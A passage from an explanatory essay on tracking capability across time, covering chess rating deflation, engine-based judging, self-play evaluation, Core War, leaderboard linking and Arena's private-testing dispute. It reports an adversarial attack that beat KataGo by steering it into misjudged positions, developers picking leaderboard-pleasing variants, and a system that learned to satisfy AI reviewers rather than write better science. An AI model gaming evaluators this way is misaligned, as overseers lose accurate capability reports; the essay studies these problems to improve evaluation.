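Sonas and Regan interpret the number of masters differently. Every January from 2010 on, between 20,000 and 21,000 players had a rating of 2200 or more, much as Regan and colleagues' curve had predicted. Sonas thinks this plateau suggests deflation, because a huge influx of young players should have produced more masters. The count is consistent with both interpretations, but Voigt's finding that players at a given rating had become stronger makes Sonas's more likely.

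### FIDE's correction and what followed

On 1 March 2024, as FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) confirms, the federation raised every rating between 1000 and 2000. FIDE set the increase at

$$0.40 \times (2000 - \text{rating})$$

FIDE's correction moved a player rated 1000 to 1400 and a player rated 1500 to 1700. FIDE also raised the rating floor from 1000 to 1400 and added two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to the calculation of first ratings, to pull extreme results towards the middle. In Sonas's simulations, deflation returned quickly if the range below 1400 stayed open, while the full set of changes would have removed about two-thirds of the shortfall in favourites' scores. The rest would remain, largely because the correction did not change ratings above 2000.

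Critics thought the plan did not go far enough. In *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*, Otto Milvang objected that the rules still lacked a way to prevent deflation, and that compressing the ratings could not show whether the large gap between Indian and German players was real. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), on the blog that Regan shares with the computer scientist Richard Lipton, called for more radical changes than Sonas had proposed. So on that blog, at least, the belief that elite ratings were stable went together with support for an overhaul.

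Players who fell below the new 1400 floor became unrated, and FIDE's *Recent changes in rating calculations* (2025) reports that the process for returning them to the rating list did not work correctly. FIDE had to recalculate past results, which also slightly changed some opponents' ratings.

In October 2025 FIDE stopped applying the 400-point rule to players rated 2650 or more. The rule treats any rating gap above 400 points as 400, which caps the favourite's expected score at 92%. Under the rule, a grandmaster with K = 10 gains 0.8 points for each win against a much weaker player. The same report describes how Switzerland will convert its national ratings into FIDE ratings from January 2026, after finding that the averages of the two rating distributions differed by only 9 points.

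It is still unclear whether the correction stopped the deflation. In May 2026, Magnus Carlsen was the only player above 2800, and ChessBase's *FIDE ratings May 2026* (2026) suggests that deflation has "perhaps" reached the elite. The lack of other players above 2800 is weak evidence for that, because Hikaru Nakamura had just dropped below 2800 by losing 18 points, mainly in a bad Candidates Tournament. The number of players above 2700, which was 45 when Regan and colleagues wrote and 35 in Howard's count, is more suggestive.

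Howard, reviewing the research in August 2026, believes that a 2700 player today is equivalent to a 2700 player in 1971 and that top players have become stronger. Howard also notes that the average rating of everyone above 2205 has stayed roughly constant since the early 1980s. That average is a poor test of drift because when ratings sink, some players fall below 2205 and are no longer counted, which keeps the average up. A better test would be to repeat Sonas's comparison of expected and actual scores and Voigt's analysis of moves on games played since March 2024.

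### Why both findings can be true

Regan and Haworth compared players rated 2200 to 2700 in periods that ended in 2009. They also analysed players rated as low as 1600, but only for 2006–2009, so they had no earlier data for comparison. The influx of low-rated newcomers grew most after 2015, and its effects took longest to reach the elite, who mostly play each other. Elite ratings could therefore hold steady from the 1970s to the 2000s while lower ratings later came to understate ability.

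Both findings also show little inflation and signs of deflation. They contradict people who see many players above 2700 and conclude that the standard has dropped. Anyone comparing two ratings should therefore check which years and which part of the scale they come from. For example, a player rated 1500 in February 2024 was rated 1700 a month later without any change in playing strength.

### Objections to using an engine as the judge

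Scores from different engines are not comparable, because a newer engine will find errors that Rybka missed. To avoid this problem, each of these studies used one engine at fixed settings for games from every period. Switching to a newer engine requires reanalyzing the original games, because an old average error can't be converted to the new engine's scale without them.

A harder problem is that Rybka 3 at this depth played at only about 2650 to 2700, by an estimate that Regan and Haworth cite. It was no stronger than the best players it evaluated, and it might have marked some of their best moves as mistakes. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) used a much stronger engine, Stockfish 16, rated over 3550 at full strength, some 700 points above Carlsen. It examined 11.6 million decisions from games of the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 seniors between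 1985 and 2021. The top players' accuracy rose from the mid-to-late 1990s until the early 2010s, then levelled off and fell slightly at the end, so the improvement at the top does not depend on using Rybka.

**Players now learn from engines**, so they may only be imitating the engine that judges their moves. Regan and colleagues reply that they care about the quality of the moves, whatever their source. This is a fair answer if the question is how well people play, but it doesn't rule out that players have memorised the engine's choices without understanding more.

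One check is to leave out the opening, where memory helps most. Bilalić and colleagues dropped the first ten moves. Voigt found that better opening knowledge did not account for the whole decline in errors. Another check is to look for a jump when a new kind of engine appears. Neural-network engines changed how computers played chess in the late 2010s, but Bilalić and colleagues found no matching jump among the best players.

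The evidence from Go is less reassuring. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that after open-source AI programs became available, professionals' first 50 moves came closer to the AI's choices, but moves 51 to 140 showed no readily visible change. Players may have learned general principles that apply mainly early in the game, or they may have memorized sequences. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that players also departed from known sequences more often after superhuman AI arrived. This suggests they weren't only copying old human games, but they could still have been copying the AI.

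Playing accurately is easier against weak opponents because they set fewer problems. Regan and colleagues saw this at the 2011 Canadian Open, where 21 players had an average IPR of 2557 over all their analysed games but 2459 in games against opponents rated 2400 or more. Some of that 98-point gap may come from which games the researchers selected, but the gap is larger than any drift in their main table.

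Including the alternative moves in the model corrects for part of this, since an obvious choice earns little credit. But positions with the same engine scores can differ in how hard they are for people. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports a reproducible skew in human results from positions an engine rates as equal. The model also gives a player no credit for setting the opponent difficult problems, and Regan and colleagues suspect it favours quiet positional players over tactical ones.

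### What AI evaluators need to copy the method

The main requirement is a judge much stronger than the systems it judges. A judge of similar strength will mark down good decisions that it fails to recognize, and this error grows as the systems improve. A frontier system could then appear to stagnate just as it overtook the judge. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* describes an engine as an imperfect but highly informative benchmark for chess decisions, because engines are far stronger than even the best human players, but there may be no comparable judge for the strongest AI systems.

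An evaluator can make a judge stronger than the players by giving it more computing time than they had or by showing it how things turned out. In some fields, an exact method can replace the judge, such as a solver for small games. A proof checker can confirm that a finished proof is correct, but it can't grade how much each step helped, so evaluators can use it to measure a pass rate but not an error per decision. To test whether a judge is strong enough, evaluators can have a much stronger or slower judge re-mark a sample. If the ranking of the top systems changes, the first judge was too weak.

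The judge also has to value the alternatives as well as the choice made, on a scale that reflects what is at stake. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which uses a chess engine to test what language models write about moves, converts engine scores into winning chances for this reason:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}} - 1\right)$$

Here c is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn. Falling two pawns behind from a level position lowers the win percentage by about 18 points, but dropping from eight pawns ahead to six lowers it by only 5. The evaluation also leaves out borderline moves, where human experts often disagree with the engine for good practical reasons.

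Other conditions follow from the chess studies:

- Evaluators should keep complete records of every decision, so that they can re-mark all the old ones when they replace the judge.
- No system under test should have trained on the judge's verdicts. Where this is hard to rule out, a second judge from a different developer is a useful check.
- The scores should predict results within at least one period, as the IPR did for players from 1600 to 2700.
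- Each comparison needs thousands of decisions. Karpov's and Kasparov's swings of more than 300 points came from single tournaments.

Unlike chess historians, AI evaluators can save the old system and give it the same positions as the new one, so neither system's opponents affect how hard its decisions are. For example, an attacking system from 2025 and its successor can both choose a next step in each of the same 5,000 recorded situations, and a fixed judge can compare their choices. The situations should come from the records of both systems, because a set drawn only from the old system's attempts may not include the harder stages that its successor can handle.

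## Testing self-play systems against past and unseen opponents

Self-play training produces a steady stream of new versions of the agent, and developers can easily save any of them to use as opponents later. They need these copies to measure progress because the win rate during training tends to stay near 50% whether or not the agents are improving.

Much of what we know about using saved opponents comes from *competitive co-evolution*, a branch of evolutionary computing in which two populations of programs or simulated robots evolve against each other. Most self-play systems today use different learning methods but have the same measurement problem.

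### Local, historical and global progress

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of progress. *Local progress* is improvement against current opponents, *historical progress* is improvement against opponents from earlier generations, and *global progress* is improvement against all possible opponents.

An agent can make local progress indefinitely without making historical or global progress. Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain how in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, using an example in which population 1 can play A or D and population 2 can play B or C.

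| Change | Population 1 plays | Population 2 plays | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | Population 1 |
| Population 2 switches to C | A | C | Population 2 |
| Population 1 switches to D | D | C | Population 1 |
| Population 2 returns to B | D | B | Population 2 |
| Population 1 returns to A | A | B | Population 1 |

Every switch turned a losing position into a winning one, yet after four switches both populations were back where they started. Watching only the current matches would have shown four successful adaptations. Testing against saved opponents would have exposed the problem at the second switch, because D beats C but loses to B, which A could beat. Simione and Nolfi report that such cycling was the most common outcome in earlier experiments, and that biologists have found it in a species of lizard.

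### How to use saved opponents

In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a plot of "current individual against ancestral opponents", or CIAO. The experimenters save the best individual on each side at regular intervals. After the run, each saved agent plays every earlier saved opponent, and each pairing becomes a coloured cell in a triangular chart. If progress has lasted, an agent should do better the older its opponents are. Cycling shows up as stripes, because the agent beats opponents from some periods and loses to those from others.

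The *master tournament*, which Dario Floreano and Stefano Nolfi were using by 1997, adds opponents from later generations. Researchers can compare successive generations of predators against a fixed set of opponents, such as the last generation of prey. The earlier predators never met these prey, so they can't have memorised how to beat them. However, the prey descend from opponents the predators did meet, so the test is only partly independent.

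A full master tournament, which compares every generation's champion with every other, can require millions of games. In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004) evolved robots that gather food for energy and then try to collide with an opponent that has less energy. They needed 288 games to compare two robots fairly, so a full tournament over 500 generations would take about 125,000 comparisons, or 36 million games. They also pointed out that counting victories can mislead. If A defeats 499 of 500 opponents and B defeats 498, A ranks higher even if B beats A.

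Their alternative is the *dominance tournament*. The first generation's champion starts a list, and a later champion joins only if it beats every champion already on it. The runs with their full method produced about 15 dominant strategies on average, so a run needs at most roughly 7,500 comparisons. The list can't contain a cycle, because each entry beats all the earlier ones. But a champion that beats 14 of 15 listed strategies and narrowly loses to the other stays off the list, even if it is the best all-round player so far.

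Researchers can also use the list to score robots from other runs. For example, a robot that can beat strategies up to the 13th of 15 scores 13/15, or 87%.

A *hall of fame* brings the saved opponents into training. New agents compete against the best individuals of past generations as well as current rivals, so they lose points if they forget how to beat an old opponent. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed the method in the 1990s, as Casas (2015) recounts in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*. Its drawback is that evaluators can no longer use those opponents as an independent test. Nolfi and Floreano's robots improved against the archived opponents they trained on, but were less effective than robots trained without an archive. Simione and Nolfi attribute this partly to overfitting, meaning that the robots had learned to beat those particular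 opponents without learning a strategy that worked more widely.

For a more independent test, evaluators can repeat the training process from different random starting points and test each agent only against opponents from the other runs. These held-out opponents may still share weaknesses that come from the training method. Hand-written opponents avoid this problem. Casas describes how Jason Noble and Richard Watson added a few fixed poker strategies to their evolving population. The strategies were far from optimal, but because they never changed, the researchers could measure objective improvement against them.

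### What the predator and prey robots showed

Simione and Nolfi evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations. A predator scored more the faster it caught the prey, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's. Every 100 generations, the program tested ten agents that had been training against ten opponents against all 80 opponents. It then ranked them with the existing population and kept the best 80. This tended to remove agents that had learned to beat only their training opponents. The table shows how the final generation did.

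| Final generation | Score against opponents from generation 10,000 | Score against current opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Predators | about 0.60 | about 0.25 |
| Prey | about 0.90 | about 0.75 |

Later predators did better than earlier ones against the final generation of prey, with significant gains up to about generation 80,000, even though the predators' score against current prey fell over the run. Anyone tracking only that score would have seen a decline. The final predators also did more than twice as well against the old prey as against their contemporaries. Prey made gains against final-generation predators until about generation 120,000. These cut-offs are rough because each comparison rests on only five runs. A control that trained agents against all opponents, without the filter, showed neither historical nor global progress.

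The later study by Nolfi and Pagliuca is more favourable to halls of fame. It compared four training methods, running each ten times with a newer learning algorithm. All four made global progress in the long term, including one that trained against randomly chosen past champions. But robots from the three archive methods sometimes got worse, and only a revised version of the filtering method improved in every phase. When the 40 best predators played the 40 best prey, predators averaged 0.28 with the basic archive method and 0.57 with the filtering method. So training against an archive doesn't have to produce overfitted agents, but it was less reliable than checking each improvement against other opponents.

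A good average can hide a serious weakness. One of the filtering method's best predators did well in general, but it spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it. Evaluators should therefore report the worst result against any single opponent alongside the average.

### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on programs written by a language model. They used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share a memory of 8,000 cells. Each warrior tries to crash its opponents and be the last one running. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite the instruction its opponent is about to execute.

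The first experiment trained programs against fixed targets. For each of 294 human-written warriors, GPT-4.1 mini wrote and repeatedly modified programs, and an evolutionary search kept the most successful ones of several behavioural types. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one of the resulting specialists could win or tie, but a single specialist could beat or tie only 27.9% of them on average. The first figure measures the whole collection, assuming someone picks the right specialist for each opponent. The second is closer to how well one system would do against an opponent it has not seen.

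In the main experiment, each of 96 runs started from a different human warrior. In every round, the model evolved a new warrior to survive battles against champions from earlier rounds, which stayed unchanged. The researchers varied the number of earlier champions each new warrior faced from one to ten. They then measured *generality*, the fraction of 317 human-written warriors that a program could beat or tie one-on-one.

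Average generality rose over the rounds for every history length. One warrior beat 80.1% of the 317 human programs and beat or tied 84.5% (268). Kumar and colleagues chose it as an example of a strong performer, so it shows what the method can reach rather than what a typical run achieves. They report the average only as a curve, which makes it hard to tell how far a typical warrior exceeded the specialists' 27.9%.

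The 317 human programs are a good frozen reference. Some of the 96 starting warriors may be among them, but each run trained against only one human program, so overlap could change a warrior's generality by at most 0.3 percentage points. The language model may also have seen some of the human programs during training, since they were public. This probably helped little, because the warriors it wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average.

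A bigger limitation is that the measure counts every human program equally. A tie with a weak program raises a warrior's generality as much as a win over an excellent one, so the measure doesn't show how close the evolved warriors came to the best human play. Also, no one trained a new opponent specifically to beat the final warriors.

The researchers also counted cycles in which warrior a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and found 77% fewer when each warrior trained against up to ten previous champions instead of one. This drop partly follows from the training goal. In any such cycle, the newest warrior must lose to one of the older two. If every new champion beat all its predecessors one-on-one, there would be no cycles, even if none of the champions could beat an outsider. The test against human programs is therefore much better evidence of global progress than the drop in cycles.

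Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against the human programs, though their code stayed just as varied. This makes separate runs less useful as a source of held-out opponents, because twenty runs that converge on similar behaviour may provide far fewer than twenty independent tests.

### When the evaluator changes with the agent

*The Red Queen hypothesis*, a July 2026 announcement from the University of Cambridge, describes what it calls preliminary work on an AI system whose evaluation gets harder as the agent gets better. The reason given is that an agent stops improving once it has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish.

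*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps an archive of agents that edit their own code, together with AI evaluators that grade them. The system divides the search into periods and freezes one evaluator for each. At the end of each period, a challenger replaces the evaluator only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with trusted answers, such as proofs that people have graded. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not on the same scale.

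The fixed examples limit how much worse the evaluator can get. Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on them, and suppose the system estimates each candidate's accuracy to within η. If it picks the candidate with the highest estimate, then

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

If each measured score is off by at most 1 percentage point, a new evaluator can be at most 2 points worse than the one it replaces. Ten replacements could lose up to 20 points if each challenger were compared only with the current evaluator. Keeping the original evaluator among the candidates would prevent this, because no winner could then be more than 2 points worse than the original.

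A rising standard doesn't by itself show that the agents improved. How well the paper supports its claims depends on what the researchers used for the final test.

| Task | Result of the full method | Comparison | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (DeepSWE benchmark) | 82.1% of held-out tasks | 75.0% for the fixed-evaluator method | The benchmark's own tests |
| Writing proofs | 4.33 out of 7 | 4.07 for a prover designed by people | Three AI graders, one from the new method |
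| Writing scientific papers | 40.5% accepted | 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator method | Four AI reviewers, one from the new method |

The coding result is the best supported, because neither the agent nor its evaluator could change the tests, and the search never used the held-out tasks. The claim that the system produces better proof graders was also tested against a fixed standard, since Iacob and colleagues compared the graders' marks with human grades.

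The proof-writing result is much weaker. Without the new method's own grader, its prover averages 4.03 and the human-designed one averages 4.08, so the lead disappears. The new prover also earns full marks on fewer proofs, 48% compared with 55%.

For paper writing, excluding the method's own reviewer hardly changes the result. The other three reviewers accepted 44% of the new writer's papers on average, against 26% for the comparison, but their individual acceptance rates for the new writer ranged from 5% to 86%. No human reviewed the papers, so the result shows that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not necessarily that it wrote better science.

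### Why one rating may not fit

When results are non-transitive, ratings can change even if no player is learning. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 75%. All three average 50%, so they get the same Elo rating. If a second, identical copy of C joins and everyone plays everyone else equally often, B's average rises to about 58% and A's falls to about 42%, so B is now rated above A.

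| Player | Average score before | Average score after | Elo rating before | Elo rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 42% | 1500 | 1456 |
| B | 50% | 58% | 1500 | 1544 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 1500 | 1500 |
| Copy of C | – | 50% | – | 1500 |

B is now rated 88 points ahead of A, so the formula predicts that it will score 62% against A, but it actually scores 25%. No agent's ability changed. The ratings changed because B gained a second opponent that it usually beats, and A gained another that it usually loses to. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that redundant agents can distort Elo ratings even when the raters fix some players' ratings in advance, so it treats its own Elo figures as supplementary.

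*Nash averaging*, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, removes the effect of such copies. If P_ij is the probability that player i beats player j, the method first converts it to log-odds:

$$a_{ij} = \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}$$

It then looks for a mixture of opponents that no player in the pool can beat on average. In other words, it finds weights p_j, adding up to 1, such that

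$$\sum_j p_j\,a_{ij} \le 0 \quad \text{for every player } i$$

This mixture is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that leaves an opponent with no profitable reply. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Each player's score is the sum on the left. In the example, A and B each get a weight of one third, and the two copies of C share the remaining third. All four players score zero, as they should. A newcomer that won 40% of its games against each of them would score −0.41, or about 70 Elo points below them.

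The resulting score is still relative, so it doesn't measure improvement shared by the whole pool. Small errors in the measured win rates can also shift the weights considerably when several players are closely matched.

To track progress with this method, evaluators can freeze the pool and its weights and play later systems against that mixture. No member of the old pool scores above zero against the mixture, so a later system that does has outperformed all of them against it. The later system could still have a weakness that no pool member can exploit.

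### Do self-play ratings overstate progress?

Suppose each of ten successive versions of a program wins 64% of its games against the version before it. Each step is worth 100 Elo points, so the ten steps add up to 1,000 points. But if half of each step came from learning to exploit the previous version's habits, the program would have gained only 500 points against outside opponents.

*Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) found that ratings based on games played during training are typically biased and differ greatly from those in a tournament between several finished programs. It recommends using the tournament ratings.

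The developers of the best-known self-play systems did test them against outside opponents. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) rated AlphaZero through a tournament between versions from different stages of training and one outside program for each game. In chess, this was Stockfish 8, whose rating they fixed at a published value. They also played longer matches against Stockfish, which are good evidence that AlphaZero was stronger under those conditions. The rating curve is harder to interpret because only one outside program connects it to other programs' ratings. If that program's style happened to suit AlphaZero, the result would have shifted.

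*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the Go program KataGo, used a broader comparison. It rated KataGo together with two independently trained programs, ELF and Leela Zero, using about 21,000 games.

Evaluators can measure the overstatement by comparing the new version's Elo gain in games against the old version with its gain when both versions play the same outside opponents. This is practical in chess because developers routinely test new engines against their own previous versions, while independent rating lists play engines from different developers against each other. But the outside opponents must be strong enough to win some games. If a new version wins every game, as the new method in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* did against a version of AlphaZero in Go, the result shows that it is stronger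 but not by how much.

### A superhuman Go program that amateurs could have saved

Tests against outside opponents can also miss a weakness that those opponents share with the system. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed version of the Go program KataGo. The attacker won over 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo was far stronger than any human. It won by steering KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo evaluated badly. Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker, even though the Elo formula would imply from its win rate that it was about 600 points stronger than KataGo.

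This is a rock-paper-scissors pattern with very large margins. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo's rating correctly described its results against ordinary opponents, but those opponents didn't look for this weakness. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs, which suggests that testing KataGo against more programs of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the weakness. A human expert learned the attack and used it successfully without a computer's help. In later tests, new defences stopped the known attacks but not newly trained attackers.

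Similar gaps exist in chess. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position from a game between Stockfish 12 and LCZero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. White had a forced checkmate in five moves, but LCZero failed to find it after examining over a million positions. A conventional chess engine would usually find such a mate almost instantly.

The relevant test for anyone who relies on an AI defender is therefore to let someone train an opponent against a frozen copy of it. A defender that withstands an opponent trained for a day may fail against one trained for a month, so the result should state how many games and how much computing power the training used.

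### Comparing agents with perfect play

In some games, a computer can work out the best move in every position. Optimal play in such a *solved game* is a fixed standard that no agent can exceed. To check its ratings, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) rated Connect Four agents both against each other and against a perfect solver.

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, often by steering the game towards familiar positions. An *expert* finds the best move in any legal position. Ratings mostly measure champion-level mastery, while attackers and unusual situations test expert-level mastery.

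Researchers trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, in which players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can force a win by leaving heaps whose sizes, written in binary and added without carrying, total zero. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the only winning first move is to take the whole heap of nine.

The agent's Elo rating against all its earlier versions rose quickly in the game with five heaps. With seven, it rose but stalled after about 420 rounds of training. By then, the network that suggests moves was barely better than chance at picking the optimal one, and the network that judges positions was right only about half the time. The full agent also searches ahead, so it probably played better than the networks' accuracy suggests. Even so, the rating had risen while the networks had learned almost nothing about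 the rule that decides the game.

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) compared ordinary self-play with a version that also learned from the solver's answers during training. They measured complete games in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square and removing it along with everything below and to the right. The player who has to take the poisoned top-left square loses.

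| Game and training | Optimal moves in the agent's own games | Games without an error | Optimal moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, self-play only | 79% | 0 of 60 | 59% |
| Connect Four, with solver's answers | 85% | 0 of 60 | 77% |
| Chomp (9 × 10), self-play only | 61% | 0 of 60 | 50% |
| Chomp (9 × 10), with solver's answers | 95% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp (10 × 11), self-play only | 47% | 0 of 60 | 40% |
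| Chomp (10 × 11), with solver's answers | 100% | 60 of 60 | 83% |

In Connect Four, the agent trained only by self-play usually made its first error within two or three moves. Some of these errors may have been harmless, because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so a move that only delayed a win could count as an error. But in the game that Kong and colleagues traced in detail, the position switched repeatedly between won, drawn and lost, so the agent also made errors that turned a winning position into a drawn or lost one.

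The last row shows why the choice of positions matters. On the larger Chomp board, the agent with the solver's answers played all 60 of its own games perfectly, yet it missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions. An evaluator who looked only at the agent's own games would have concluded that it had mastered the board. The samples of random positions are small, with 34 to 56 in each game, so the percentages are rough.

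## Putting language-model results from different dates on one scale

Nobody can compute the best possible cover letter or travel plan the way a solver can compute the best move in Connect Four. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) therefore uses people's votes to compare language models on such requests. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, as *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains. Votes cast when the names are visible don't count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

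### How votes become ratings

Arena first used the Elo rule, which updates ratings after each game and suits players whose strength changes. Most models stay the same after release, so in December 2023 the site's operators switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all votes at once (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). If voters prefer model A to model B in 60% of the votes that aren't ties, the fit puts A about 70 points ahead, though both models' results against other models also affect the gap.

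The current fit can also include the circumstances of a vote:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = s_A - s_B + c\,x$$

Here s is a model's strength, x describes something about the battle other than the models' quality, and c is its estimated effect. Arena uses such terms to adjust for the style of the answers. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these votes are biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that had been answering. The terms keep these biases out of the ratings.

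Arena also publishes a *rank spread*, the range of ranks a model could have given all the models' confidence intervals. In one table, the top four models scored 1550 ± 13, 1547 ± 7, 1533 ± 8 and 1526 ± 8. The leader's score could be as low as 1537. The second and third models could both be above that, but the fourth could be no higher than 1534, so the leader's rank spread is 1 to 3.

### What happens to a model that doesn't change

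A model that enters a leaderboard in first place and never changes will rank sixth once five stronger models have joined. Its rating can stay the same if the operators keep the scale's zero point fixed.

It is not entirely clear how Arena does this for the boards based on votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the leaderboards, includes an example whose top model is rated 1124, while leading models on the site score around 1500. The site may add a constant, or its top models may be further above the average because it lists many older, weaker models. We can still check whether an old model's score has moved. Claude Opus 4.6 is at 1501 ± 6 in CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the table from spring 2026, and at 1505 in a later Arena listing, after Arena had added dozens of new models. The two listings may not refer to exactly the same settings, but the zero point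 seems to have held steady over those months.

The voters and their questions change even if the zero point stays fixed. The chats that Arena started counting in May 2026 contain longer and harder requests and more coding. Suppose an old model beats a rival in 60% of votes on everyday questions but would win only 40% on today's coding requests. If the old model was retired before the coding requests arrived, its rating stays 70 points above the rival's, although today's voters would put it 70 points below. Arena still uses past votes on retired models to calculate ratings, which helps put old and new models on one scale, but it can't collect new votes on them.

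Agent Arena, a separate board for models that carry out tasks with tools, had a more obvious problem. Arena scored each model by how much better its sessions went than those of a baseline mix of models, usually with equal weights:

$$\text{score}(m) = \bar{Y}_m - \sum_b p_b\,\bar{Y}_b$$

Here Ȳ is the average outcome of sessions with a given model, and p_b is the weight of model b in the mix. Replacing a weak model in the mix with a strong one therefore lowered every other model's score, just as a strong newcomer lowers the old leader's rating on a leaderboard with a fixed mean. On 18 November 2026 Arena tied these scores to a set of established models, so that a score "doesn't drop just because the field average changes" (Releasebot, *Arena AI Release Notes*). Arena also retired a measure of how often models call tools that don't exist, because frontier models now rarely do so.

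### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large developers. Developers could test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the best one's score. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also found that developers of proprietary models received more of Arena's data, and that Arena retired many models without announcing it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes their count of 205 unannounced retirements among 243 public models.

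Arena replied that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that picking the best score gives a small advantage, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports that figure. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models will on average score 2.2 standard errors, or 14 points, above its true rating. If the operators then pool 9,000 fresh votes with the old ones, the excess shrinks to 3 or 4 points. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models it tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive.

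But fresh votes correct only for luck in the earlier votes. If the 27 variants really differed, Meta could choose the one that Arena's voters liked best, and it would also score well in later votes from similar people. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. It is a problem for tracking capability if the chosen variant is more pleasant to read but no better at anything else.

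Access to Arena's data raises the same problem. Singh and colleagues estimated that training on more of it could improve results on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, by up to 112% in relative terms. Arena correctly objected that this figure doesn't apply to the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has 500 questions and an AI judge. Still, the experiment is evidence that models can learn what scores well on Arena-style questions. If developers get better at training for this every year, Arena ratings will rise faster than general ability.

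### Linking through shared opponents

*Linking* means putting two sets of results on one scale using something they share. Suppose evaluators fitted ratings to one pool of models in 2025 and to another in 2026, setting the zero point separately each time, and four unchanged models were in both pools.

| Shared model | 2025 rating | 2026 rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1180 | 1330 | +150 |
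| B | 1260 | 1406 | +146 |
| C | 1340 | 1494 | +154 |
| D | 1300 | 1395 | +95 |

A, B and C are each rated about 150 points higher on the 2026 scale, so subtracting 150 from the 2026 ratings puts them on the 2025 scale. D's shift differs from theirs by 55 points. If that is more than the margin of error, D or the way it was tested has changed, and the evaluators should leave D out of the link until they know what changed. If D had been the only shared model, every comparison between the two years would have been wrong by 55 points, and the evaluators could not have detected the error from the results.

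The blogger datamager used shared models in this way to join four versions of an index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The resulting scale sets OpenAI's o1, at its launch in December 2024, to 1200. GPT-4 Turbo is at 530 on it and the recent frontier at about 1900. (These are not Elo ratings, so the differences don't predict win rates.)

### Linking through shared test questions

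Results from ordinary tests can be linked too. *Item response theory*, which educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams, treats a test item much like an opponent with a fixed rating:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

C is the model's ability, D is the item's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. When C equals D, the chance of success, P, is 50%. The Elo formula is the same curve with an opponent's rating in place of D and one slope for every game. The item can be a single question or a whole benchmark, and for a benchmark P is the expected score.

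Suppose an old model scores 90% on test 1 and 30% on test 2, a new model scores 80% on test 2 and 25% on test 3, and all three tests have a slope α of 0.1. Solving the formula for C − D gives ln(P/(1 − P))/α, so the old model is 8.5 points below the difficulty of test 2 and the new model is 13.9 points above it. The new model leads by about 22 points. The same calculation shows that test 3 is about 55 points harder than test 1, even though neither model was tested on both.

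The link depends entirely on test 2. If that test's questions had leaked into the new model's training data, and the model would have scored 50% without the leak, its lead would be only 8.5 points.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses this formula to combine a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the approach behind it.

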